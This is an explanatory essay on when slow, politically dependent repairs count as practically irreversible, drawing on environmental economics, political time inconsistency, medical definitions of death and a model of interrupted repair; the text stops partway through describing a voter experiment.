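# Repair that outlasts governments and generations: when a recoverable loss becomes irreversible in practice

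## What it means to call a repairable loss irreversible

A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it. The term is used in physics, medicine, economics and environmental law, and in public debate it usually serves as a warning that a loss calls for more caution than one people can repair. Many losses are neither clearly reversible nor clearly irreversible. People know how to repair them, but the repair takes decades, and whether anyone will finish it depends as much on governments and voters as on the thing lost.

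Repair after an accident can take about a year or several decades. On 1 August 2007, a motorway bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed and killed 13 people. The deaths were irreversible, but a new bridge opened thirteen months later, during the same term of the governor of Minnesota. In March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan melted down. Under the plan that the Japanese government and the plant's owner adopted that December, decommissioning would take 30 to 40 years to complete. All of the planned work is possible in principle, but no minister who approved it could expect to be in office when it ends, and some of the people who will have to finish it had not been born when it began.

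### The senses of the word

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" in writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle. That principle is roughly the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. For each sense, Manson identified what kinds of things it applies to and whether it only describes them or also partly evaluates them.

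The thermodynamic sense of "irreversible" is the strictest. Entropy, a measure of how widely energy and matter have dispersed, never falls in an isolated system. A process is reversible only if total entropy stays the same (ΔS = 0), and every real process raises it (ΔS > 0). Both the collapse of the Minneapolis bridge and its reconstruction were irreversible by this standard, so it cannot help anyone decide which losses to fear.

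Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, noted that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time passes. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get that afternoon back. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, pointed out the opposite problem: people could in principle undo the effects of any change, given enough time, energy and resources, so a careless definition makes nothing irreversible. They held that a useful definition must avoid both results. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, offered a narrower conception to answer the charge that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible.

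A person who has died or a species that has gone extinct cannot be brought back by any known means, which sets these losses apart from others. Even here, the boundary is not firm. Cole argued in *The reversibility of death* that the irreversibility condition in medical definitions of death is ambiguous and has unacceptable consequences on any plausible reading. The ambiguity can arise because a condition that one hospital cannot reverse today may be reversible in fifty years. For a milder case, a 2019 post on a BMJ blog gave the example of a friend who assures someone with a bad cold that its effects are "entirely reversible". This is true but gives little comfort, because the patient wants to feel better now and can only wait.

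#### The original or its function

Whether a loss can be repaired also depends on what has to come back. If the loss is of one particular thing, no replacement will do. Pols and Romijn used the example of the Eiffel Tower. Paris could build another, but people who valued the original for itself would still have lost it. Sunstein made a related point about species. People who mourn an extinct species mean that the loss is large, but also that what they lost is distinct in kind and that no sum of money measures it. Sunstein's later article on legal remedies, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), called some losses irreparable in the sense that nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or that whatever can be done is not enough.

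The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a ...". It ranges from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. The degree of reversibility depends on how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how far something else can substitute for what is gone. Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on how much weight people give to strict identity and how much to performance. People value a bridge almost entirely for its performance, but they may value a holy place entirely for its identity, in which case the idea of repair does not apply.

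The functional reading suits skills and institutions. A country that has lost its experienced bridge inspectors needs inspectors who find the cracks, but they don't have to be the same people.

#### Too costly

Once function is the standard, whether a loss is irreversible depends largely on what it would cost to reverse. Sunstein doubted that any clear line separates reversible effects from irreversible ones, and suggested a continuum based on the cost of reversing them. People can restore even lost forests, though the cost is sometimes prohibitive. Verbruggen likewise proposed measuring how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, and made that cost depend on time, since an action that is cheap to undo this year may be ruinously expensive to undo in twenty years.

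Economists also use "irreversible" in a narrower sense, for sunk costs, meaning money that the spender cannot get back. Spending on advertising is irreversible in this sense, spending on office equipment is partly so because the equipment resells for less than it cost, and buying bonds is reversible. This sense underlies the economic argument for paying to keep options open. Sunstein stressed that preventing climate change also sinks money, so there may be irreversible losses whether or not a government acts. Repair sinks money too, and a government that pays for three years of a forty-year programme and then stops may have little to show for it.

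Reversibility often depends on several factors, including costs and public support, according to the ecologists James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer, cited by Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. If they are right, the same damaged wetland could be reversible in a country whose voters will pay to restore it and irreversible in a neighbouring country whose voters won't.

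#### Too slow

The sense of "irreversible" that matters most for the Fukushima case concerns time. Its best-known definition is in the *Glossary* to the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The *Glossary* calls a disturbed state of a system irreversible on a given time scale if recovery by natural processes "takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest".

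The wording had changed since the fifth report, and Buhr and colleagues compared the two versions. The older one compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the disturbed state, and named centuries to millennia as the time scale of interest for that report. Suppose a fish stock collapses in five years and would recover by itself in forty. The older wording compares the forty years with the five. The newer wording ignores how long the collapse took and compares the forty years with the time scale that matters to whoever is asking. The loss is therefore reversible for a climatologist who thinks in centuries but irreversible for a fisheries ministry that plans five years ahead.

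Two features of the IPCC definition limit how far it applies to human institutions. It leaves the time scale of interest open, which is sensible in a glossary, but nobody can use the definition to classify a loss until they choose a time scale. It also counts only recovery "due to natural processes", and no natural process rebuilds a disbanded inspectorate. For skills and institutions, the relevant duration is how long deliberate repair takes, and somebody has to start that repair, pay for it and keep it going.

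Other climate scientists have come closer to this practical meaning. Olivier Boucher and co-authors, in a 2012 definition collected by Buhr and colleagues, called a system irreversible if it returns to its initial state only on a time scale far longer than people normally consider practical. Tim Lenton, who studies climate tipping points, warned in 2014 that a change may be reversible in principle but not in practice.

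### How often writers leave the time scale out

Buhr and colleagues searched the natural-science literature on environmental change caused by people and read 996 articles in full. They found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantive part in the argument. Of these, 68 (74.7%) did not explicitly define either term. In the literature they surveyed, 27.5% contained statements that warned against an outcome or signalled urgency.

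The articles specified time somewhat better, with 54.9% placing the change on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia and 18.7% giving no clear timescale. Some used phrases such as "on human timescales", which could mean ten years or a hundred. The review left out research on combined social and ecological systems, so its percentages do not show how social scientists use the word, and they may be no more careful. *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* describes a similar confusion in disarmament, where actors have often meant different, and sometimes conflicting, things by "irreversibility".

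Buhr and colleagues report that two influential papers on tipping points separated an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years from a "political time horizon" of decades, up to a century. Even the political horizon is long, since a century covers twenty full terms of a five-year parliament. Buhr and colleagues also note that researchers may have centuries in mind when they call a change reversible, while ecosystem managers think in years and decades, so the two groups can use the word correctly and still misunderstand each other.

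Legislators have left the same gap. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure among the serious incidents that providers of high-risk AI systems must report. The Act's definitions do not include "irreversible", and the clause sets no time scale. Providers must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, so they have to judge quickly whether it is irreversible, without knowing whether the standard is a week without electricity or a decade without it.

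### Restoration time and planning horizons

Comparing how long a repair takes with how long people will keep working on it requires two quantities. The first is the restoration time, R, which runs from the start of repair until a lost function is back at an agreed level. Years of neglect before the repair starts do not count towards R, although they may lengthen it. The level has to be agreed because partial recovery is common and people can dispute when it is enough. Until the work is over, R is a forecast, like the estimate of 30 to 40 years for Fukushima.

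The planning horizon, H, is how far ahead an actor lets consequences affect its decisions. An actor may know about consequences beyond this horizon. For example, a finance minister may have read a forecast for 2060 and still give it no weight in this year's budget.

The electoral horizon is the planning horizon set by the next election. Americans elect their House of Representatives every two years and their president every four. Australia's lower house sits for up to three years, Germany's for four and Britain's for up to five. Many governments do not last that long. Italy has had more than sixty since 1946. A repair may also begin partway through a term, and when elections are held every four years, the next one is on average two years away. A three-year repair fits into a four-year term only if it starts within the first year. A repair that takes more than five years outlasts a full term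 of any of these offices, whenever it starts.

*Reversibility and Democracy* (MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen, 2025) described reversibility as essential to democracy because the possibility of reversing laws and policies drives competitive elections. Repair programmes can be reversed too, since voters can remove a government that is halfway through repairing a harm.

The generational horizon is about 25 to 30 years, the time in which one cohort of adults replaces another. It has a precedent in political science, where Detlef Sprinz in 2009 defined a long-term policy problem as one that lasts at least a human generation, involves deep uncertainty made worse by the length of time, and has the character of a public good both in how it arises and in how people respond to it. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) quotes and explains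 this definition, and includes restoring severely degraded ecosystems among its examples. It describes long-term problems as especially prone to time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best when made is no longer best for those in charge when it is due to be carried out.

Sprinz's definition requires more than a long duration. A forty-year repair with a well-understood method and a single owner who both pays for it and benefits from it would meet the duration condition but perhaps neither of the other two. It might also be much easier to finish.

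### The horizon test

The horizon test is a proposed rule for supplying the number that the IPCC definition leaves open. It takes as the time scale of interest the planning horizon of those who must carry out the repair. A loss is then practically irreversible when R > H. The rule has two versions, according to whose horizon goes into the comparison:

- **Electoral version.** A loss is practically irreversible if its restoration time exceeds the time to the next election that the responsible government faces when repair begins, which is usually two to five years at most.
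- **Generational version.** A loss is practically irreversible if its restoration time exceeds the time in which one cohort of adults replaces another, about 25 to 30 years.

Any loss that is irreversible under the generational version is also irreversible under the electoral version. Under both, the Minneapolis bridge is reversible and Fukushima is irreversible. The two versions differ on losses that take roughly five to 25 years to restore. If a country lets a medical specialty die out and needs twelve years to train new specialists, the loss is irreversible under the electoral version but reversible under the generational one.

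Pols and Romijn's definition is the closest to the generational version. They call a change irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer, the party cannot acquire the means to undo them, and the party has reason to regard what it lost as irreplaceable. They added a matching clause for harmful things that a change creates, such as nuclear waste. Their example was the 99-year land leases that the government of Tanzania granted to foreign investors. Such a lease may not be irreversible for the country, but it can be for the smallholders who farmed the land.

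Pols and Romijn measured against the lifetime of those who suffer the change, whereas the horizon test uses the planning horizon of those who would have to repair it. The two standards can give different results. Farmers may gladly wait ten years for a repair, but if they depend on a ministry that plans no further than the next budget, the repair fails the electoral version of the test.

The test also differs from the condition it is meant to detect. A loss is irreversible in practice if people could repair it but, given how they and their institutions behave, very probably will not. R > H only compares two durations, and the hypothesis that this comparison predicts whether the loss will be repaired could be false. A repair that took forty years, continued under ten governments and reached the agreed level would be evidence against both versions.

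## The argument for judging irreversibility by political horizons, and a model of interrupted repair

A government can rebuild a bridge with one decision and the money to carry it out. A 30-year repair needs money in thirty annual budgets and, where parliaments sit for five years, support through six terms. The government in any of those terms can stop the work. The argument for the horizon test starts from these facts and adds that no government can oblige the next one to continue, and that many of the people harmed will die before the lost function returns. If so, anyone deciding whether to risk such a loss would be unwise to count on getting it back.

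### Why a later government may stop

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the standard account of time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society is best off if nobody builds houses there, so the government declares that it will never pay for dams. But once houses are built, dams become the best policy. People foresee this and build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The declaration fails even though everyone agrees on the goal, but a law against building on the plain would have worked.

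Kydland and Prescott called a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one, given what has already happened and that later policymakers will choose in the same way. In their two-period version, the public's first decision, x₁, depends on the policy it expects in the second period, π₂. Whoever sets π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given, and so ignores how the expectation of π₂ influenced it. The consistent policy is therefore the best one only if that influence is zero or x₁ has no effect on the social goal.

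A programme to replace a lost corps of bridge inspectors has the same structure. It depends on young engineers who spend years in training because the government promises them posts. If they expect a later finance minister to cut the posts, fewer of them enrol. The programme then trains fewer inspectors, and the cut becomes easier to justify.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that short-sightedness does not cause the failure, since their policymaker considers the whole future and still ends up with the worse result. This is a problem for a test based on planning horizons, because a ministry with an unlimited horizon could still fail to complete a ten-year repair if the people it relies on do not believe its promises.

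In that account all policymakers share one goal, whereas real governments lose power to opponents who have other priorities. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, showed that rotation in office is enough to make policy time-inconsistent, even if no individual voter or politician has that problem. In their model, money is worth more to a party when it holds office and can decide how to spend it. The party then gives everything after the present period an extra discount:

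β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b

Here p is the party's chance of holding office in any later period, Δ is the extra value of money to the party in power, and b scales the benefit of consuming now. If a party is certain to stay in office, p = 1 and the bias disappears. If p is 0.5 and Δ is 40% of b, then β is 0.8. A government wants its successors to put in 1/β times the effort they will choose, which is 25% more in this case. Each government hopes that later ones will do the work and puts off its own share.

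Elections can add to the delay. Bonfiglioli and Gancia (2013), in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, assumed that voters judge an incumbent's ability by current results and cannot see how much the incumbent has invested in policies that pay off later. An incumbent can therefore look more able by investing less. Rational voters expect this and are not fooled, but an incumbent who invested properly would produce worse current results than they expect and might lose office. This bias toward underinvestment weakens in turbulent times, when voters can infer little about ability from results. Limiting politicians to one term removes the bias, but also removes a reason to work hard and the voters' chance to keep a good incumbent. The bias should be weaker for repairs with visible progress, because it depends on what voters cannot see.

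*The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2022) models a chain of governments that each inherit a forest and decide what fraction to clear. In the model, a party gains more from clearing land itself than from letting a rival do it, so it has less reason to leave the trees standing if it expects later governments to clear them. As a result, a small rise in the value of farmland can cause a large rise in clearing. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Convince a Country Not to Chop Down Its Rainforest* reports that Harstad's illustrative calibration for Brazil gave a multiplier of around 2.

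Paying to keep a forest is similar to paying for repair, although clearing a forest is not the same as failing to repair something. A lobby that wants a hectare cleared has to pay once, while a donor who wants it kept must pay in every period. Norway paid Brazil $1.2 billion for the sharp fall in deforestation between 2005 and 2012. In 2019 the two governments disagreed over how freely Brazil could use the money, and Norway suspended the funding. Harstad also cites a finding by Bohn and Deacon that insecure ownership speeds up logging but tends to slow oil production, because oil needs investment up front. Repair also needs investment up front, and a party that doubts it will be in office to enjoy the results has little reason to pay for the early years.

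Many of the people with most at stake also die before a long repair ends. Someone who is 55 when a 30-year repair begins will be 85 when it ends, if nobody interrupts it. For many people of that age, the loss will last for the rest of their lives even if the country recovers what it lost, which is close to Pols and Romijn's standard. Their deaths may weaken political support for the repair, because people who remember a working service are probably its most committed advocates. After a generation, most voters will never have used it.

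The argument so far shows only that governments can abandon a slow repair and often have reasons to. The horizon test requires the stronger claim that they very probably will. Whether that claim is true depends on the continuation probability, which is the chance that a repair effort survives from one term of government to the next.

### Why irreversibility justifies paying more for prevention

The label matters because of a result that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published in 1974, the same year as similar work by Claude Henry. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should demand a higher return before doing something irreversible. The extra amount is the option value, meaning the value of remaining free to choose later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument with two periods and a piece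 of land that a planner can either preserve or develop. Development is permanent. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown, θ, which the planner learns when that period starts. The two choices are then worth:

- **Preserve now:** B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- **Develop now:** B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 0 stands for preserved land, 1 for developed land, and E for the expected value. A planner who preserves the land can wait to see θ and pick the better use, so the maximum is inside the expectation. A planner who ignores the chance to learn would compare the two expected values and take the larger. The option value is the first planner's valuation of preservation minus the second's, and it is never negative.

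Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to close its only school for bridge inspectors. In the second period it will learn whether sensors can replace inspectors, and it thinks the chances are even. An open school will be worth 100 million if inspectors are still needed and nothing if they are not. Closing the school frees staff and buildings worth 40 million in either case. The expected value of an open school is 50 million, so a ministry that ignores learning would pay at most 10 million today to keep it open. A ministry that plans to decide after learning the result will get 100 million if it needs inspectors and 40 million from closing the school if it doesn't. That averages 70 million, so it should pay up to 30 million to keep the school open for now. The option value is the difference, 20 million.

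These figures assume that a closed school stays closed. If the ministry could reopen it instantly and at no cost, closing it would rule out no future choice, and the ministry should pay nothing to keep it open. In intermediate cases, where an attempt to rebuild the school has a chance s of succeeding, the ministry should pay at most 30(1 − s) million to keep it open. This leaves out the cost of rebuilding and the years without inspectors, both of which would raise the figure.

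The formula provides the best argument for counting political failure as a form of irreversibility. A low s affects the ministry's decision in the same way whether nobody knows how to train inspectors or no government will pay for the training long enough. But the formula does not support a sharp cut-off like the one in the horizon test, since the justified payment falls smoothly as s rises.

Caution can be justified even without uncertainty. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, studied a plan for a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the United States. They expected demand for wilderness to grow and the dam's advantage to shrink as other ways of generating power became cheaper. Because nobody could undo the development, they concluded that it can be right to forgo a project that pays today if people would soon want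 to reverse it.

A slow repair can still undo the damage, but the value of a late recovery depends on the discount rate. At 5% a year, the first 30 years account for 77% of the present value of a constant, permanent benefit, and at 3% they account for 59%. If nothing comes back until the repair is complete, ordinary cost-benefit analysis at these rates therefore treats a 30-year loss as more than half as bad as a permanent one, even when no government interrupts the work. People who give future generations equal weight would disagree, since a 30-year loss is small compared with one that never ends.

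Option value exists only if waiting brings information, as Fisher pointed out, and OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Sometimes people learn by going ahead. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a dangerous and irreversible technology about which people learn both by developing it and by waiting. In the model, restraint now preserves the option of halting later but slows learning by doing. With hindsight, the paper judges that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal and did not cause significant harm.

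Prevention can also require spending that can't be recovered. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the example of long-lived low-emission investments that become stranded if policy or science turns out differently than expected. The inspectors' school is an easier case because a ministry that keeps it open this year can still close it next year.

### Objections to the test

#### "Will not" and "cannot"

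One objection is that the test confuses a loss nobody will repair with a loss nobody can repair. Doctors and philosophers have argued over the same distinction in organ donation after a patient's heart has stopped. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* sets out the neurologist James Bernat's proposed definitions. A loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore it. It is permanent if the function will not return by itself and doctors have decided not to attempt resuscitation. Every irreversible loss is permanent, but a permanent loss may have been reversible.

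According to *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, doctors already use the weaker standard of permanence when they determine death from the loss of circulation, although the concept of death requires irreversibility. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium on such donation, replies that permanence is not a kind of irreversibility. It quotes an example by the philosopher Don Marquis in which Joe's heart stops and Fred, a physician who regards Joe as a rival, refuses to give the resuscitation that would have saved him. If permanent loss were the same as irreversible loss, Fred would have done nothing wrong.

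A minister who cancels a workable repair and then calls the loss irreversible is in Fred's position, and the objection is right about such a minister. The objection is much weaker when the test is applied before the loss occurs. A swimmer deciding whether to enter a dangerous current needs to know whether rescue will come, and it matters little whether the lifeguards are absent or unwilling. The test can therefore guide decisions about prevention. Once the damage is done, people who could repair it should not use their own unwillingness as a reason to leave it unrepaired.

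#### A label that discourages repair

If officials call a loss irreversible, they may stop trying to reverse it, and when it persists, they will seem to have been right. *Death, unity, and the brain* raises the same objection to permanence as a test in medicine, because the test becomes "self-fulfilling" if nobody is going to intervene.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one American centre who were unresponsive after resuscitation. In 1,431 cases the patient died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when treatment may have been limited, so nobody could observe what continued treatment would have achieved. The researchers had 38 experts review these cases in small groups. In 913 cases (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive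 at 1% or more, and in 227 of those, everyone who reviewed the case did. Most of the estimates were low, and at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases. Still, doctors who treat all these deaths as inevitable are learning from outcomes that their own pessimism helped to produce.

Better forecasting can reduce the danger. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and stayed on treatment for at least four weeks. Single tests sometimes indicated a bad prognosis for patients who later did well. Among patients with two or more unfavourable results within 14 days, none had a good outcome after a year. They excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early, but they accept that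 some self-fulfilling bias may remain.

A government could copy the method by waiting before it gives up on a repair, looking for several independent signs of failure and checking them again after an election. However, its forecasts would be harder to validate than a hospital's. Some patients stay on treatment despite a poor prognosis, but governments rarely keep funding a programme they have given up on to test whether they were right.

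In politics, Harstad's multiplier gives a reason to take the objection seriously, because a government that expects its successors to give up has less reason to begin. Pessimism can also have the opposite effect. Sprinz and Tørstad describe a model by Johannes Urpelainen in which a "green" government adopts stronger policies if it fears that a "brown" one will replace it. The two models are about different choices, and the contrast may depend partly on whether early work can outlast the government that does it. If it can, a government that expects to lose has good reason to do as much as possible while in office.

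#### Worse government, more irreversible damage

Under the electoral version of the test, a loss that takes four years to repair, starting just after an election, counts as practically irreversible in Australia but reversible in Britain, because Australian terms are shorter. Under a government that planned only a month ahead, almost every loss would count as irreversible. It seems strange that the same damage should become irreversible because the people in charge are worse.

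Doctors have met this difficulty too. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* criticises the physician Sam Shemie for assuming, without defending the view, that the ability to restore circulation depends on where the heart stops, which treatments are available and what people have decided in advance. The article also lists how long doctors wait before accepting the loss of circulation as permanent, from two minutes in Pittsburgh to 20 in Sweden. A patient who would be pronounced dead in Pittsburgh could therefore still count as alive in Sweden.

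This kind of relativity is acceptable in a forecast. Just as a person with a weak heart has good reason to be more careful far from a hospital, a country with unstable governments has good reason to be more careful with institutions it would struggle to rebuild. The relativity is a problem when assigning blame or compensation. A company that ruins a fishery should not owe less because the local ministry is too disorganised to restore it, so a court would do better to look at restoration time, which depends much less on who is in office. Forecasters can base the continuation probability on a country's record instead of its present ministers' intentions, so that ministers can't make a loss count as irreversible by announcing that they plan to ignore it.

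#### Long projects do get finished

Governments keep many promises for longer than one term, so it is hard to believe the electoral version's implication that no repair longer than a term will succeed. Patents, Kydland and Prescott's own second example, are one such promise. Society would gain by letting everyone copy an invention once it exists, but governments commonly protect inventors for 20 years because few people would invent under a government that broke its word.

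Several arrangements make a long commitment more credible. Governments can delegate it to a body outside everyday politics, as many have done by giving central banks control of monetary policy. Sprinz and Tørstad observe that governments have been much less willing to do this for climate and biodiversity, and that even the European Union has never created autonomous regulators in these fields. A policy can also gain supporters over time. The Dutch parliament kept a subsidy for household solar panels in 2023, despite proposals to abolish it, because many citizens had already bought panels. Compensating people harmed by a policy can help too. Sprinz and Tørstad cite a study in which a "just transition" agreement won electoral support among Spanish coal workers, and another in which Milan residents affected by an uncompensated ban on polluting cars moved towards a populist party.

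Treaties are another way to tie successors' hands. Standard theory predicts that no more than three countries will join an ambitious binding agreement on emissions. In Harstad and Kessler's model the limit is higher when governments want to commit their own successors:

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²)

Here m is the number of members, γ is the harm a unit of a country's emissions does at home, and ε is the harm it does in each other country. If β is 0.8 and the harm in each other country is a tenth of the harm at home, up to eight countries will join. If the harm is equal everywhere, as with climate change, the limit stays at three. A treaty therefore seems most useful as a commitment device when the problem is mainly domestic, as the loss of a country's own skills or institutions would be.

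A defender of the horizon test can reply that finished projects are easier to find than abandoned ones, so examples of success do not show how often projects fail. Systematic evidence is also thin. Sprinz and Tørstad found that most evaluations of climate policy instruments cover only five to 15 years. This reply supports using the test as a warning, but not using R > H as a rule. A repair that outlasts the next election has to survive at least one change of term. The danger depends on the continuation probability and on what happens to the work if a government stops it.

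### A model of interrupted repair

A simple model shows both dependencies. Suppose a repair needs n terms of work. In each term, the government does the work with probability q and neglects it with probability 1 − q, whatever earlier governments did. This includes the first term, because a government may announce a repair and then do nothing. The chance that the work finishes without a break is qⁿ.

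If a break only pauses the work, the repair needs n successful terms in any order. Each success takes 1/q terms on average, so the expected total is n/q terms.

If a break undoes everything, the repair needs n successful terms in a row. Let Eₖ be the expected number of terms until there have been k in a row. Reaching k requires first reaching k − 1 and then trying one more term. With probability 1 − q that term fails and the count returns to zero, which gives:

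Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q)Eₖ

Solving this from E₀ = 0 upwards gives an expected total of (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ) terms.

A 30-year repair with five-year terms has n = 6. The table compares it with 15-year and 60-year repairs. The values of q are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

| Work needed | q | Chance of an unbroken run | Average time if a break pauses work | Average time if a break undoes everything |
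|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.9 | 73% | 17 years | 19 years |
| 15 years | 0.8 | 51% | 19 years | 24 years |
| 30 years | 0.9 | 53% | 33 years | 44 years |
| 30 years | 0.8 | 26% | 37.5 years | 70 years |
| 60 years | 0.9 | 28% | 67 years | 127 years |
| 60 years | 0.8 | 7% | 75 years | 339 years |

Even if nine governments in ten continue the work (q = 0.9), a 30-year repair has only a 53% chance of avoiding any interruption, or 59% if the first term is certain. But an interruption need not do much harm. If completed work doesn't deteriorate during breaks, they add 11% to the average repair time at q = 0.9 and 25% at q = 0.8, however long the repair is.

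When interrupted work decays, the delay grows faster than the length of the repair. At q = 0.8, a 30-year repair that restarts after every break takes 70 years on average, 40 more than planned. If breaks only pause the work, a 60-year repair overruns by 15 years on average. Whether interrupted work decays therefore affects political delay more than the length of the repair does. Decay also lowers the chance of meeting a deadline. At the same q, the 30-year repair has an 80% chance of being finished within 40 years if breaks only pause it, and a 37% chance if they undo it.

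Most real repairs fall between these cases. Cleaned soil usually stays clean when the money runs out, and a half-built embankment may need only some patching. A training programme is more fragile, because its instructors find other jobs and its students leave before they can work unsupervised. A sensible plan for a fragile repair would therefore divide it into stages that each produce something lasting, preferably within one term.

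The model optimistically assumes that a government that inherits an abandoned repair is as likely to work on it as one that inherits a running repair. In practice, restarting is probably harder, because the inertia that protects a running programme works against one that has stopped. If the chance of restarting in any term is r, and breaks do not damage the finished work, the expected number of terms becomes n(1 + (1 − q)/r). With q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, a 30-year repair takes 60 years on average.

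If r is zero, any break is final and qⁿ becomes the chance that the repair is ever completed. In the example of the inspectors' school, a 30-year rebuilding effort would then have a 53% chance of success at q = 0.9, and the ministry should pay up to about 14 million to avoid closing the school. At q = 0.8 the figure is about 22 million, compared with 30 million if rebuilding were impossible. If "very probably will not" means a chance of success below 10%, a loss that takes 30 years to repair is irreversible in practice only when q is below about 0.68, even if every break is final.

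The electoral version of the horizon test puts every repair in the table in the same class, although their prospects differ enormously. The model's own weakness is that it treats q as fixed and each term as independent. Harstad's argument implies that q falls when governments expect their successors to quit. This should hurt fragile repairs most, since a later break would waste all the earlier spending. The Dutch solar subsidy suggests that q can also rise as more people benefit.

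### Repairs that finish by themselves

Some slow restorations require only a short political effort. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that would fade once people stopped causing them from effects that people would have to actively reverse. Damage to the ozone layer is close to the first kind, as the layer is recovering slowly after governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged it.

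For such repairs, n should count only the terms in which somebody has to act. If one term of work starts a recovery that then continues unaided for 30 years, the chance of success is q, which is 90% and 80% in the two illustrations, instead of 53% and 26%. Both versions of the horizon test can misclassify these losses because they compare the planning horizon with the whole restoration time. It would be better to compare it with the years of work needed.

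Few repairs are entirely safe after the first decision, but a repair is more secure when ending it takes more effort than letting it continue. A collapsed fish stock may recover without help in forty years, but only if every government during that time enforces the limits on fishing, and any of them can lift the limits quickly. Removing a dam so that salmon can return is more secure, because a later government would have to build another dam to stop the recovery.

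Governments can sometimes create this advantage by law. Sprinz and Tørstad mention semi-automatic policies, which follow a fixed rule instead of a fresh political decision each time. A training programme with an automatic source of funds would still need instructors and students every year, so it would not finish by itself as a river's recovery does. But parliament would need a majority to repeal it, whereas an annual grant lapses if nobody renews it.

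## Experiments and surveys on how far ahead voters and politicians look

Whether a repair survives a change of government depends partly on whether voters will keep paying for benefits they do not yet have, and on whether politicians expect voters to punish them for asking. A long repair is what political scientists call a policy investment, a policy that imposes costs now for larger benefits later. If the electoral version of the horizon test is right, voters' support should drop if the benefits would arrive after the next election. Under the generational version, support should drop when the benefits are about 25 to 30 years away.

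### Impatience, uncertainty and distrust

People may prefer an early benefit for several reasons, and each has different consequences for a thirty-year repair.

An impatient voter values a benefit less simply because it comes later. Economists usually model this as a constant yearly discount. At 4.6% a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for 26% of the same benefit today, even if the repair is guaranteed to succeed. A government could win over such a voter only by lowering the early costs, promising a larger benefit or delivering part of it sooner.

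A voter may care about the future as much as the present but doubt that a policy will work, even if every government carries it out. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggested that people may favour near-term problems over the long-term future because they rationally prefer more certain outcomes. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, modelled perfectly patient people whose forecasts are noisy. The noisier the forecast, the more these people rely on what they expected beforehand. Suppose they expected no benefit beforehand, errors are normally distributed, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, t, in years. The forecast then gets a weight of 1/(1 + at), where a is the variance added each year divided by the variance of the prior expectation. If a is 0.1, a forecast benefit counts for half its value at ten years and a quarter at thirty. Pilot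 projects and proven methods should reduce this kind of doubt.

A distrustful voter thinks the repair would work but expects some later government to cancel it or spend the money on something else. Suppose this voter gives the repair an 80% chance of surviving each five-year term and treats any break as final. The repair then has a 26% chance of lasting six terms, so the voter gives it 26% of its full value, the same weight as the impatient voter did. The two would also agree about a repair of 10 or 20 years, so we cannot tell from their choices which of them is impatient. Only the distrustful voter would change sides if the government put the money in a fund that its successors could not easily divert.

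### Choices between invented policies

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two invented policies that differ in several features at once and picks one. A computer draws the features at random. In February 2019, researchers gave seven such choices to each of about 830 Finns of voting age. The policies had seven features, and a respondent might have faced a choice like this:

| Feature | Policy A | Policy B |
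|---|---|---|
| Area | Health | Education |
| Who decides | National government | Municipality |
| When benefits arrive | 0–2 years | 20–30 years |
| Cost | Significant tax increase | Small tax increase |
| Chance of the promised effects | Relatively likely | Very likely |
| Effect on living conditions | Slight improvement | Significant improvement |
| Who supports it | Politicians and experts | Experts, but politicians are sceptical |

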